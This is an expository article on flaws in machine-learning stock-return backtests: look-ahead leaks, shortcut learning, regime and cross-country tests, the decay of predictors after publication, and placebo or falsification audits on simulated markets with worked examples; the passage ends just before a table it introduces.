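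The labels in this experiment record the tone of a post, not how the share price moved afterwards, and ten companies are a small sample. Caron, Müller and Kriebel (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Bias in Machine Learning*, extended the approach to tables of numbers and categories, the form most stock data take. They use stricter splits to detect a shortcut and then try to reduce its effect, for instance by excluding the features responsible, a step they call exploratory. On simulated and real data, including credit ratings, models that relied on shortcuts failed to generalise once the distribution shifted.

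Data for a model that forecasts returns should be split chronologically as well as by company. Otherwise the held-out companies cover the same months as the training companies, and the model can again learn whether returns were generally high or low in each month.

### Leaks inside a correct chronological split

A chronological split controls which rows the model trains on, but not how the numbers in those rows were calculated. In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) switched on one leak at a time, keeping everything else the same, to measure how much damage this can do.

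The study used daily prices and volumes for 439 US and 186 Chinese shares and tested each year from 2016 to 2024 in a walk-forward design. Every strategy bought the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and paid trading costs of 0.05%. In the clean version, the model uses data up to one day's close and trades at the next day's opening price. The table gives results for three of the six model types, for US shares and a five-day forecast. Ridge regression is a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, and the momentum rule ranks shares by their return over the past 20 days.

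| Change to the backtest | Momentum rule | Ridge regression | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean Sharpe ratio) | 0.49 | 0.68 | −0.20 |
| Rolling averages and similar features reach three days ahead | 0.00 | +19.43 | +9.19 |
| Trade at the day's open, using data from the whole day | +5.41 | +21.65 | +6.09 |
| Scale features with statistics from the full sample | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.38 |
| Link related shares using later returns | 0.00 | −0.05 | +0.26 |
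| Trade at the same close that completes the signal | +0.03 | −0.03 | +0.41 |

Two of the leaks produce implausibly high Sharpe ratios. The second change in the table is easy to make by accident because a daily price record stores the open, high, low, close and volume in one row. The momentum rule gains nothing from features that include future data, because the 20-day return it uses was not altered, but it gains a lot from trading at a price that had already passed.

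Full-sample scaling, which textbooks warn against, made almost no difference here. A plausible reason is that it shifts a feature by the same amount for every share, which barely changes their ranking, and these portfolios depend only on the ranking. It could distort the results of a market-timing model more. For example, comparing the interest rate in 1965 with the average for the whole record would give the model information about rates in later decades.

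The small numbers in the transformer column may be more dangerous in practice, because a change in Sharpe ratio from −0.20 to 0.21 looks like an ordinary improvement, while nobody would believe a ratio of 20. This change could also be noise, since trading at the same close lowered the transformer's Sharpe ratio by 0.31 for Chinese shares with a 20-day forecast.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a check that other researchers could copy. For ridge regression in 2024, they altered only the data after the decision date. The clean model's scores did not change, but those of the model with features that used later data did. Any forecast that changes when only later data change has a leak, and a tester can detect it without knowing where it is in the code.

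That check would miss leaks that are already in the historical record. Four are common:

- **Surviving companies.** Many datasets start from today's index members, and Zhang and colleagues did not model how such a list changes over time. Imagine 100 shares that have fallen sharply. Over the next year 20 go bankrupt and lose everything, while the other 80 rise by 20%. Buying all 100 loses 4%, but a dataset without the bankrupt companies shows a gain of 20%. Databases can also add a company together with its earlier history once it has become successful. To limit this, Li and colleagues leave out each company until it has been in their accounting database for two years.
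- **Revised data.** Statistical agencies revise figures for employment and national output, sometimes years later. A backtest on the latest version lets the model trade on numbers that nobody had. The remedy is to store each figure as first published, along with the date.
- **Publication delays.** Li and colleagues allow for these by matching accounts from one calendar year with returns that start in July of the next, at least six months later.
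- **Memorised outcomes.** A language model may have read about the test period during its own training, which no split of the backtest data can undo.

Such errors can get past peer review. Bianchi, Büchner and colleagues (2021) published a *Corrigendum* to their study of bond returns because it had used information that was not available at the time of the forecast. The correction lowered the out-of-sample $R^2$, but their neural networks' predictions remained statistically and economically significant.

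### The dispute over machine-learning earnings forecasts

In another case, the correction appears to have removed the whole result. In *Man versus Machine Learning*, Van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023) trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to forecast company earnings from company accounts, economic data and professional analysts' forecasts. They measured the analysts' bias as the analysts' forecast minus the model's. If analysts forecast earnings of $5 a share and the model forecast $4, the analysts were $1 too optimistic by this measure. Shares with the most overoptimistic analyst forecasts later earned lower returns.

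Van Binsbergen and colleagues were well aware of leaks and criticised earlier linear models for using variables that researchers had picked after seeing which ones worked. Their own model considered a broad set of variables at every point in time, and they concluded, "We, therefore, do not incur any data leakage." They also noted that their model's predictive power stayed fairly stable over the years, while most of the profit from one well-known linear model disappeared after the 2000s.

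Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025), in *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, disagree. A strategy that trades against the analysts' predicted errors had an alpha of 1.54% a month in the original setup, with a t-statistic of 5.84. They attribute its advantage over older methods to look-ahead bias, and report that the alpha vanishes once they remove the bias. Other machine-learning models, and combinations of them, did not restore it. They also found that linear models forecast just as accurately and earned better trading profits, the reverse of the original claim. *Expectations Matter*, a later paper on machine-learning earnings forecasts, cites a corrigendum that the original authors posted in January 2025.

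The original defence does not rule out leaks. Using a broad set of variables protects against hindsight in choosing them, but it does not guarantee that every value was available on its date. Stable results over the years do not settle the matter either, because a leak that is present every year produces a steady profit. In the experiment with deliberate leaks, the two large leaks raised the Sharpe ratio of ridge regression in all nine test years in both countries.

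Forecasting earnings better than analysts is different from being able to profit from those forecasts. *Expectations Matter* reports that 80% of the machine forecasts it evaluated fail to beat the analysts, but that the most accurate one beats them consistently, largely by correcting predictable errors. Part of the original idea may therefore still hold. But much depends on modelling choices, so a forecaster would have to have been able to pick the most accurate model in advance.

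### Predictors an investor could have known

Researchers can also introduce hindsight through their choice of inputs. Gu and colleagues' model weights 94 characteristics using only past data, but researchers singled out many of those characteristics later, because they had predicted returns in the decades covered by the backtest. Li and colleagues give the example of asset growth, which became known as a predictor of returns through a 2008 paper. A backtest that includes it from the 1980s assumes that investors already knew to consider it.

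To avoid this, Li and colleagues built their list of inputs mechanically, applying 76 transformations, such as ratios and yearly changes, to each of 240 items from company accounts. After dropping meaningless and redundant combinations, they had 18,113 signals, both good and bad. Investors have analysed company accounts since at least the 1930s, so it is reasonable to assume that someone in 1987 could have considered such a list.

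They trained boosted regression trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A portfolio that bought the top tenth of shares and sold the bottom tenth short earned 0.95% a month with a Sharpe ratio of 1.02 when shares were weighted equally, and 0.40% a month with a Sharpe ratio of 0.30 when they were weighted by market value. When they gave the same method a large collection of published predictors, the equal-weighted portfolio earned 5.18% a month with a Sharpe ratio of 3.68.

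Hindsight is probably not the only reason for this gap. The published predictors include information that is not in company accounts, such as last month's return, which tends to reverse. When Li and colleagues removed that predictor, the 5.18% fell only to 4.87%. They also tried shorter lists of the more prominent accounting items, in case thousands of useless signals were weakening the model's predictions, and found no significant improvement. In an earlier draft, Li, Yan and colleagues (2022) were more cautious, writing that the study was not meant as a direct comparison because differences in data and method may have contributed to the gap.

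The earlier draft also shows that the trees performed much worse on new years than on the years used to fit them. When the researchers fitted and evaluated the trees on the same years, the equal-weighted portfolio earned more than 3% a month and the $R^2$ was between 1.21% and 1.65%. In the walk-forward test, the portfolio earned 0.92% a month and the $R^2$ was 0.28%.

Some hindsight remains even in this design. Li and colleagues use LightGBM, a boosted-tree program released in 2017, to simulate decisions from 1987 onwards. Investors in 1987 could not have used it, and researchers now favour boosted trees partly because they have done well on this kind of data.

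Azevedo, Hoegner and Velikov, in *The Expected Returns on Machine-Learning Strategies*, use a different rule for what an investor could have known. A predictor enters their model only once someone has published it. For the test year 2005 this leaves 137 of 320 predictors. They started with a typical backtest of nine strategies from 2000 onwards, without trading costs, and then made it more realistic in three steps:

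1. Restricting the test to the years from 2005, when trading conditions were closer to today's, lowered the average Sharpe ratio by 11%.
2. Allowing only predictors that were already published lowered it by about 26%.
3. Subtracting trading costs lowered it by about 15%.

Together, the steps reduced performance by about 57% on average, and most strategies ended up with a Sharpe ratio no higher than the market's. Because the steps were applied in sequence, the share of the decline attributed to each depends partly on their order. The second step removes hindsight, but it also leaves the model with predictors that other investors may already have been trading on.

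Losses varied widely around the average. A network with two hidden layers lost 92% of its performance, while an LSTM, a type of network designed for sequences, lost only 23% and kept a Sharpe ratio of 0.84 after costs. Azevedo and colleagues conclude that sophisticated strategies remain profitable. Five of the nine had a statistically significant alpha after costs, more than luck would normally produce. But the Sharpe ratio of 0.84 comes from the best of the nine strategies, and an investor in 2005 would have had to choose it without seeing the results.

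If a strategy still makes money after all these restrictions, its profit did not come from the leaks they block, but it may still come from a shortcut such as "buy technology shares". If technology shares outperform throughout the data, that rule passes even when a researcher also holds out a random half of all companies, because that half also contains technology companies. The test would catch the shortcut only if its data left out the technology sector or included years in which the sector lagged.

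## Testing in other regimes, countries and later periods

To expose a shortcut such as "buy technology shares", a researcher needs to test the AI in conditions where that rule loses money but a genuine signal still works. A different regime or country, or a later period, may provide those conditions.

### Designing a test that the shortcut should fail

Testing a model on unfamiliar data does not always expose a shortcut. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived the conditions under which a distribution shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features. They also audited leading out-of-distribution datasets in machine learning and concluded that most are probably unsuitable for this purpose. The test data differ from the training data, but not in a way that makes relying on the shortcut harmful. An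 investor would make the same mistake by testing the technology rule on Taiwanese shares from years when technology led in Taiwan too.

A better design starts from the suspected shortcut:

1. Write down the shortcut, the genuine signal it could be mistaken for, and what each should earn under different conditions.
2. Choose conditions in which the shortcut should lose money and the genuine signal should not. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic.
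3. Fix the dates, the countries and the pass mark before calculating any result. Someone who tries twelve definitions of a crisis and reports the most flattering one has brought selection bias back in.
4. Keep the whole group out of training and out of the choice of settings. If the test regime is high inflation, the model must not see a single month of high inflation beforehand.
5. Report the result for the worst group as well as the average.

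Three examples show what the first two steps might produce:

| Suspected shortcut | Genuine signal it resembles | Conditions that separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Buy technology shares | Investors react slowly to earnings news | 2000 to 2002, when technology shares collapsed |
| Buy whatever gains from falling interest rates | Investors underestimate growth | 2022, when rates rose quickly |
| Prefer US shares to foreign ones | Investors undervalue profitable companies | Years in which the US market lagged |

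The last step matters because an average can hide a failure. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes chest X-ray models that improved overall but got worse for patients with certain conditions, such as an enlarged heart.

In finance, though, chance alone can make the worst group look bad. Suppose a model has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 in each of ten countries and is tested over ten years. Each estimate has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{10} = 0.32$. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the ten estimates will average about 0.5 − 1.54 × 0.32 = 0.01, so the model will typically seem worthless in one country even though it works equally well in all of them. A researcher who named the problem country in advance does not need to allow for this effect.

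### Finding out what moved

A model can do badly in a held-out regime because the inputs changed or because their relation to returns changed. Finding out which happened is useful because the remedies differ.

To check whether the inputs differ between the training and test data, a researcher can remove the returns and dates and train a classifier to tell which set each row came from. If the classifier sees equal numbers of rows from each set, accuracy near 50% on new rows means it has found no difference. If accuracy is near 100%, the inputs differ, and the features the classifier relies on show which ones.

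Sometimes the difference is trivial. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Distribution Shift in Stock Price Data via Return-Volatility Normalization*, give the example of a share that trades between 100 and 120 in one period and between 60 and 80 in another. Its daily returns have a standard deviation of 5% in the first period and 12% in the second. A classifier could separate the two periods by price alone. Lee and colleagues remove such differences by rescaling each day's log return:

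$$\varepsilon_t = \frac{\ln(S_t/S_{t-1}) - \hat{m}}{\hat{\sigma}}$$

Here $S_t$ is the closing price, $\hat{m}$ the share's estimated average log return and $\hat{\sigma}$ its estimated volatility. The paper reports better forecasts for most of the models tested, with an average gain of over 0.7 in the Sharpe ratio. However, if the relation itself has changed, rescaling cannot correct for the change and the classifier cannot detect it.

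Checking the relation requires returns. Each month the researcher sorts shares by the feature in question, subtracts the average return of the bottom fifth from that of the top fifth, and compares the result across periods. Suppose this difference averaged 0.8% a month over 120 training months and 0.2% over 60 test months, with a monthly standard deviation of 4% in both. The drop of 0.6 points has a standard error of

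$$4\% \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{120} + \tfrac{1}{60}} = 0.63\%$$

so three quarters of the profit has gone and the change is still within ordinary noise.

Both things usually move together. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) introduces a method that divides the lost performance between them by comparing the two periods on inputs that occur in both. If an input $x$ has frequency $p(x)$ in the training regime and $q(x)$ in the test regime, its frequency in this shared distribution $S$ is

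$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

which is large only where both frequencies are. Write $e_P(x)$ and $e_Q(x)$ for the model's error rate at $x$ in the two regimes. The total increase in error then splits into three parts:

$$E_Q[e_Q] - E_P[e_P] = \big(E_S[e_P] - E_P[e_P]\big) + \big(E_S[e_Q] - E_S[e_P]\big) + \big(E_Q[e_Q] - E_S[e_Q]\big)$$

The first part is the performance lost because familiar but difficult inputs appear more often. The middle part measures the effect of the changed relation between inputs and outcomes, because both terms in the subtraction use the same inputs. The final part is the performance lost on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

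An invented example shows the calculation for a model that forecasts whether the market will rise or fall:

| | Low inflation | High inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of months in the training regime | 90% | 10% |
| Share of months in the test regime | 30% | 70% |
| Error rate on held-out months, training regime | 40% | 46% |
| Error rate, test regime | 44% | 52% |

The overall error rate rises 9 points, from 40.6% to 49.6%. On the shared distribution, which is 72% low-inflation and 28% high-inflation months, it rises from 41.7% to 46.2%, so about 4.6 of the 9 points come from the changed relation. Another 1.1 points come from familiar but harder months, and 3.4 from months that were rare in training.

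With real data, $p$ and $q$ are unknown, but the classifier's probabilities can replace them. If the two sets are equally large, each training row's weight is the classifier's probability that the row came from the test set, and each test row's weight is the probability that it came from the training set.

The method fails if the regimes do not overlap. If inflation had been low in every training month and high in every test month, the two regimes would have no shared inputs to compare. Noise is the more common problem. A test regime of 120 months would contain only 36 with low inflation, and the error rate for those months would have a standard error of about 8 points, twice the change from 40% to 44%.

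### How often the relation itself changes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this decomposition to tabular data from the US Census and from traffic records. They trained 22 kinds of model, each with 200 settings, on data from one place or period and tested them on data from another. In 169 pairs of training and test data, accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In the main analysis, the changed relation accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2% of those pairs, although the paper's introduction gives 80% as the share of pairs where it was the main cause.

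They examined seven pairs more closely. The final column shows how well a straight line relates a model's accuracy on the training distribution to its accuracy after the shift, across all models and settings.

| Task and shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Due to changed relation | $R^2$ of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
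| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health cover, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health cover, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people (simulated) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features are the cause. Zuo and Wang give the formula behind this idea. Suppose an outcome $Y$ depends on observed causes $C$ and an unobserved cause $U$. In environment $e$, a model can learn only

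$$P_e(Y \mid C) = \int P(Y \mid C, U)\,P_e(U \mid C)\,dU$$

The mechanism $P(Y \mid C, U)$ may be the same everywhere, but the observed relation between $C$ and $Y$ changes whenever the distribution of $U$ given $C$ does. Stock returns fit this description well because no dataset directly records investors' appetite for risk. If investors become more cautious, the same balance sheet can go with a different expected return.

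Later work supports the general finding. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a version of the same study revised in August 2025, covers eight datasets and 172 pairs. Changes in the relation between inputs and outcome are still the most common kind of shift. Methods designed to be robust to distribution shift did no better than ordinary ones, and the choice of model type and settings mattered more than the details of the robust method. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) covers 7,650 shifts between places, but all come from three Census datasets.

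None of this measures how often relations change in markets. Investors worry mainly about shifts over time, and the only one in the table came mostly from the inputs. But share prices can change once investors discover a predictor, whereas people's incomes do not change because a statistician has found a way to predict them. The Census results are a good reason to run the decomposition on market data, but investors cannot use them to predict its result.

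### The dispute over accuracy on the line

Testing in other regimes would be less important if the model with the best ordinary test score were also the best after a shift. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found roughly this for many image tasks, including satellite and wildlife images. Accuracy on the training distribution correlated strongly with accuracy on shifted data, whatever the model's design, settings, training time or amount of training data. They reported exceptions, such as some artificial distortions and a set of tissue images.

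Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues attribute the pattern to the datasets. The correlation disappears when a shift makes the shortcut harmful, but few popular datasets contain such a shift. The results from Liu and colleagues are consistent with this. The straight line fits fairly well in the two cases where the inputs changed, with an $R^2$ of 0.75 and 0.84, and poorly in the five where the relation between inputs and labels changed, with values from 0.04 to 0.51. In most image tasks only the inputs can change, because a photograph of a zebra shows a zebra wherever it was taken. Both sides may therefore be right about the shifts they studied.

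Averaging can also create the pattern. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for subsets in which higher accuracy on the training distribution went with lower accuracy after the shift. Some of these subsets made up more than half of the test set. Because the method searches for such subsets, finding small ones would mean little, but subsets of that size are harder to dismiss.

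The same thing could easily happen with a trading model. Suppose a test contains 60 calm months and 40 crisis months. Model A is right in 58% of the calm months and 45% of the crisis months. Model B is right in 54% of the calm months and 50% of the crisis months. Model A is more accurate overall, at 52.8% to model B's 52.4%, but an investor who fears the next crisis should prefer model B.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed that noisy data and irrelevant features together can produce a negative correlation between models' ordinary scores and their scores after a shift, so that the models with the best ordinary scores do worst after it. Return data are extremely noisy, and many stock models have hundreds of inputs that may be irrelevant. An investor can check the correlation by training several dozen versions of a model on calm years and comparing their scores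 on other calm years with their scores in a crisis.

### Predictors after publication and in other countries

Finance has large out-of-distribution tests because researchers can test published predictors in later years and foreign markets. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) tested 97 predictors of US stock returns on data from after their original samples. Compared with the original samples, returns were on average 26% lower between the end of the sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication. At those rates of decline, a predictor that originally earned 1% a month would have earned 0.74% and then 0.42%.

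This decline may have occurred because the original findings were at least partly luck, or because investors read about genuine signals and traded most of the profit away. Either could also explain why an investor's model has stopped working.

The timing of the decline in returns helps separate statistical bias from trading by informed investors. Returns that came from luck should disappear as soon as the original sample ends, whereas most investors cannot trade on a finding before they hear of it. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat the 26% decline between the end of the sample and publication as an upper limit on the effect of statistical bias, since some investors may have known about the predictor before publication. They attribute the further 32-point decline after publication to trading by investors who learned from the research.

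Trading costs offer a second clue. If investors trade a signal away, more of it should survive where trading is expensive or risky. McLean and Pontiff found that returns were higher for portfolios concentrated in illiquid shares and in shares with large price swings unrelated to the wider market. Portfolios based on published predictors also became more correlated with one another after publication, as expected if the same investors had started trading them all. The predictors with the highest original returns declined the most, which fits both explanations, since the highest returns are likely to owe the most to luck and large profits also attract the most competition.

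These averages are weak evidence about any single predictor. If all 97 had originally earned the same return, a 26% decline could mean that each lost about a quarter of its return, or that about a quarter of them became worthless and the rest were unaffected. Publication also always comes after the original sample, and trading became much cheaper over those decades. A fair test therefore compares predictors that were already public with predictors that were not, in the same calendar years.

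Foreign data provide another check, because a coincidence in US data should not recur abroad. Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, examined 153 factors using data from 93 countries. Their Bayesian model pulls each estimated alpha towards zero and uses the results of similar factors and other countries to improve the estimate. They concluded that about 82% of the factors replicate and that the factors also work outside the US. This is strong evidence against the view that most published factors are false discoveries. However, the model can raise the estimate for a weak factor because similar factors did well, so the overall conclusion is more reliable than the result for any one factor.

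The 93 countries also provide fewer than 93 independent tests, because markets move together. If a strategy's returns in any two of $n$ countries have a correlation of $\rho$, the average across countries is as precise as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent countries. With 93 countries and a correlation of 0.1 this comes to about nine, and with a correlation of 0.3 to about three. A shortcut can also work everywhere at once, as the technology rule would in a decade when technology shares led worldwide.

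A signal that works in the US but fails in Japan may still be genuine in the US. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* cites a 2025 study of 32 markets by Choi and colleagues, which found that neural networks trained for a single market outperformed global ones because they captured local relations between company characteristics and returns. This defence is convincing only if the explanation for the signal gave reason to expect the failure before the test, for example because the profit comes from a US rule that forces certain funds to sell.

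### News models in four economic periods

Models that read text face a further difficulty because the language of financial news changes with the economy. In *Quantifying Semantic Shift in Financial NLP*, Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained three models to predict the next day's return from news about 110 large US companies. The models were an LSTM that used word frequencies, a transformer that read the text itself, and a transformer that combined word frequencies with numerical summaries of sentences. The table gives their mean squared errors.

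| Period | LSTM | Text transformer | Feature transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Covid (November to December 2019) | 3.08 | 2.80 | 3.19 |
| Covid (January to 23 March 2020) | 3.74 | 40.95 | 32.02 |
| After the first shock (May to 1 July 2020) | 3.48 | 4.44 | 3.76 |
| Rising interest rates (mid-February to mid-June 2022) | 6.47 | 5.09 | 7.01 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that transformers are more sensitive to changes in financial narratives, but their experiment does not establish this. They trained and tested each model within the same period, using the first 60% of the data for training and the last 20% for testing, so no model trained on 2019 data was tested on data from the pandemic.

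The error may also have jumped to 40.95 simply because share prices moved more. If news arrived at a steady rate, the last fifth of the Covid data covers roughly 7 to 23 March 2020, when the whole US market often moved by more than 5% in a day. Even a forecast of zero for every share would have had a very large squared error in those weeks. Sun and colleagues report no such baseline, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from worse forecasts and how much from larger returns. The LSTM's error of 3.74 corresponds to a typical miss of less than 2%, which is surprisingly small for such a volatile fortnight and makes it doubtful that the three columns are comparable.

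The cross-industry results also need caution. Models trained on financial companies and tested on healthcare had errors of about 0.20 with text alone and between 0.47 and 0.51 with the extra features, but Sun and colleagues say the feature-based models generalise better. Another table in the same paper gives the text-only error as 0.501.

Their comparison of similar events is more informative. For news about company earnings, the distance between sentence representations was 1.82 between the months before Covid and the Covid period, about twice the distance within each period (0.92 and 0.87). The inputs shifted, because the language changed even though the type of event did not. To find out whether the relation between inputs and outcomes changed too, a researcher would have to train models on news from 2019, test them on news from 2020, and score each against a forecast of zero.

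### Few regimes, and signals that work in only some of them

A common objection to regime tests is that history contains too few regimes. The industry data in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* run from 1987 to 2016 and include three US recessions. A worthless strategy with an even chance of making money in each recession would have a one-in-eight chance of making money in all three. More months of data from the same recession improve the estimate for that recession but don't increase the number of recessions available for testing.

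The labels are also assigned in hindsight. The National Bureau of Economic Research, whose recession dates most US researchers use, announced only in December 2008 that a recession had begun a year earlier. Researchers can still use such dates to group the results of a model that never saw them. But if the model switches strategy when the regime changes, the researcher needs a rule that an investor could have applied at the time, such as "the latest published inflation rate is above 4%".

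A more fundamental objection is that a genuine signal may work in only one regime. A strategy that buys what distressed funds have to sell should earn most of its profit during crises and very little in calm years, so it would fail a test that required it to work everywhere. The researcher can instead state beforehand where the signal should work, then test whether it works in other episodes of that kind and earns roughly nothing elsewhere. The signal can still fail either part of this test. However, the first objection becomes more serious, because only a handful of crises now count.

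Zuo and Wang argue that even an unstable feature can be worth using if the new inputs show whether it is still reliable. Their method trains on many environments to learn how to recognize from the inputs when a feature has become unreliable. It outperformed fixed sets of features in simulations and in two applications, although the gains were small in one of them, predicting income from Census data.

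Investors would struggle to find enough suitable environments for this method. The simulations used 20 training environments for each type of shift, with 100 observations in each, and the method can only learn from environments in which the feature sometimes failed. An investor with data from three recessions cannot learn much about which warning signs precede a failure. A model that switches features in this way also has to pass the regime test as a whole, including its switching rule, because a flexible rule can fit three past recessions by chance.

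More history would supply more regimes, but a model trained on all of it would mix old relations with new ones. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* bounds a model's excess error by three terms: the limits of the type of model, the noise from having too little data, and the largest distance between today's distribution and that of any period in the training window. A longer window reduces the noise but can increase the distance. The paper also proves that, in the worst case, no estimation method can avoid the error this distance causes.

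Its experiments forecast returns for 17 US industries from 1990 to 2016. During the three recessions, a simple linear model trained on the latest 64 months beat a random forest trained on all available history in more than half of the industries. The researchers then built a procedure that compares many combinations of model and training window, choosing for each comparison how far back to look. These are its out-of-sample $R^2$ values in the recessions:

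| Recession | Adaptive procedure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2.7% | 0.9% for the shortest fixed window; medium and long windows negative |
| 2001 | 12.5% | 11.7% for the best long window |
| 2008 | 4.1% | 3.9% for the best long window |

The procedure's advantage is clear in the 1990 recession but slight in the other two. Over the whole period, it raised the monthly Sharpe ratio from 0.30 to 0.33. Some of its inputs are monthly figures assigned to every trading day of the month, which would leak future information if the model received a month's figure before the month ended.

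A walk-forward test can cover every regime in several decades of data even if it retrains the model on only the latest 64 months each time. Such a test evaluates the procedure of repeated retraining. The most recent version of the model may never have been trained or tested on a recession.

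## Placebo tests on data with nothing to find

A researcher who tries enough strategies will eventually find one that made money in every past market regime, even if none of them has merit. Harvey (2015) illustrated this with 200 series of random returns with a true average of zero. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1 and a t-statistic (the average return divided by its standard error) of 2.91. By convention, a t-statistic above 1.96 or below -1.96 counts as significant, because a single strategy with a true average return of zero would exceed those limits by chance only 5% of the time.

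A researcher can guard against such luck by running a placebo test on data without any signal, or by correcting the result from real data for the number of attempts.

### The best of many worthless strategies

Suppose a researcher tests $K$ independent strategies without skill and keeps the one whose t-statistic is furthest from zero. Strategies that reliably lose money count too, because the researcher can reverse their trades. To leading order, the average of this largest absolute t-statistic is $\sqrt{2\ln(2K)}$, which gives 3.3 for 100 strategies.

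That is too high for a search of this size. All 100 absolute t-statistics stay below $x$ with probability $[2\Phi(x)-1]^{100}$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the true average is

$$\int_0^\infty \left(1-[2\Phi(x)-1]^{100}\right)dx = 2.75$$

Over ten years, a t-statistic of 2.75 corresponds to an annual Sharpe ratio of $2.75/\sqrt{10} = 0.87$. The probability that at least one of the 100 strategies looks significant is 99.4%.

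A longer record lowers the Sharpe ratio that luck can produce. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) describes a minimum backtest length based on this relation. For the best of 100 worthless strategies to have an average Sharpe ratio below 1, the record has to cover more than about $2.75^2 = 7.6$ years.

Real searches mostly try variations on one idea, and their returns are correlated. A common way to allow for this is to calculate an effective number of trials from the correlations $\rho_{ij}$ between all pairs of strategies, counting each strategy's correlation of 1 with itself:

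$$K_{eff} = \frac{K^2}{\sum_{i,j}\rho_{ij}^2}$$

For 100 strategies that all have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the sum is 100 + 9,900 × 0.25 = 2,575, and the effective number is 10,000 / 2,575 = 3.9.

This greatly understates the harm done by the search. Half the variance of each t-statistic comes from a shared component, but the researcher still picks the best of 100 separate draws of the other half. The best absolute t-statistic averages about 2.36, roughly what 33 independent strategies would produce, whereas four would average only 1.46. The effective number works much better for separate groups of near-copies, because picking among near-copies gains almost nothing.

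### The falsification audit

The falsification audit, which dates from April 2026, turns the placebo idea into a set procedure:

1. Simulate markets in which nobody can predict returns.
2. Run the entire research process on them many times without changing anything, including the choice of features, the tuning and the trading rules.
3. Reject the process if its walk-forward t-statistic is larger than chance would allow in any of the markets.
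4. If the process passes, run it on real data and measure the gap between the best in-sample t-statistic and the walk-forward t-statistic of the same strategy. Flag the result if the gap is larger than 99% of the gaps that arise on simulated data.

There are five simulated markets, each aimed at a different fault:

| Simulated market | How returns behave | Fault it should expose |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | Independent draws with constant volatility | Selection bias |
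| Switching volatility | Calm periods alternate with periods three times as volatile | Scaling that uses later volatility |
| Bid-ask bounce | Recorded prices jump between what buyers and sellers accept | Trading at prices nobody could get |
| Single factor | All returns come from one factor with a zero average, plus noise | Factor exposure mistaken for alpha |
| Volatility clustering | Large moves tend to follow large moves | Faulty significance tests |

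The last market shows how returns can have realistic volatility but no predictable direction. Each day's return is $r_t = \sqrt{h_t}\,z_t$, where $z_t$ is a random draw with an average of zero and the variance follows

$$h_t = \omega + 0.10\,r_{t-1}^2 + 0.85\,h_{t-1}$$

A large move yesterday raises today's variance, but it carries no information about whether today's return will be positive or negative.

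The audit's formal definition appears to derive the threshold in the third step from repeated runs of the process under test. A process with a leak would make huge profits in all of those runs, which would raise the threshold, so the process could still pass. The simulations avoid this by taking the threshold from a strategy that trades at random.

### False alarms and missed signals

The table shows how often four simple processes produced a significant t-statistic in 1,000 simulations.

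| Process | White noise, in-sample | White noise, walk-forward | Bid-ask bounce, walk-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade at random | 6.0% | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| Pick the best of 100 random predictors | 99.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Bet against yesterday's move | 5.6% | 4.1% | 100% |
| Use tomorrow's return | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Random trading sets off false alarms in about 5% of runs, as it should. The process that uses tomorrow's return fails every time. Picking the best of 100 predictors passes the walk-forward stage because the selection uses only earlier data. In a related simulation, the best predictor's absolute t-statistic averaged 2.79 in-sample and 0.82 afterwards. With 1,000 predictors, the in-sample average rose to 3.48, while the later average was 0.80, the same as for any strategy without skill. A large gap therefore shows that the in-sample result should be heavily discounted, not that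 the process is faulty. But if the researcher repeats the walk-forward test and keeps the best version, the walk-forward result becomes inflated too, so the placebo runs must include those repetitions.

Results from the bid-ask market are harder to interpret. Its recorded returns are predictable because a trade at the seller's price tends to come before one at the buyer's price. Betting against yesterday's move makes money on paper, but an investor would lose that profit to the difference between the two prices. Any competent model will find this pattern, so a failure in this market is evidence of unrealistic trading assumptions in the backtest, which a researcher can fix without changing the model.

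In a separate experiment, false-alarm rates were well above the expected 5%. The rate was 36.4% for a process that shuffled its data before splitting them and 9.2% for a walk-forward version.

To measure how often the walk-forward stage detects a genuine signal, the audit simulated ten years of daily returns in which part of each large move continued the next day. It tuned the strategy on the first 60% of the days and tested it on the rest. The table gives the share of simulations with a significant walk-forward result.

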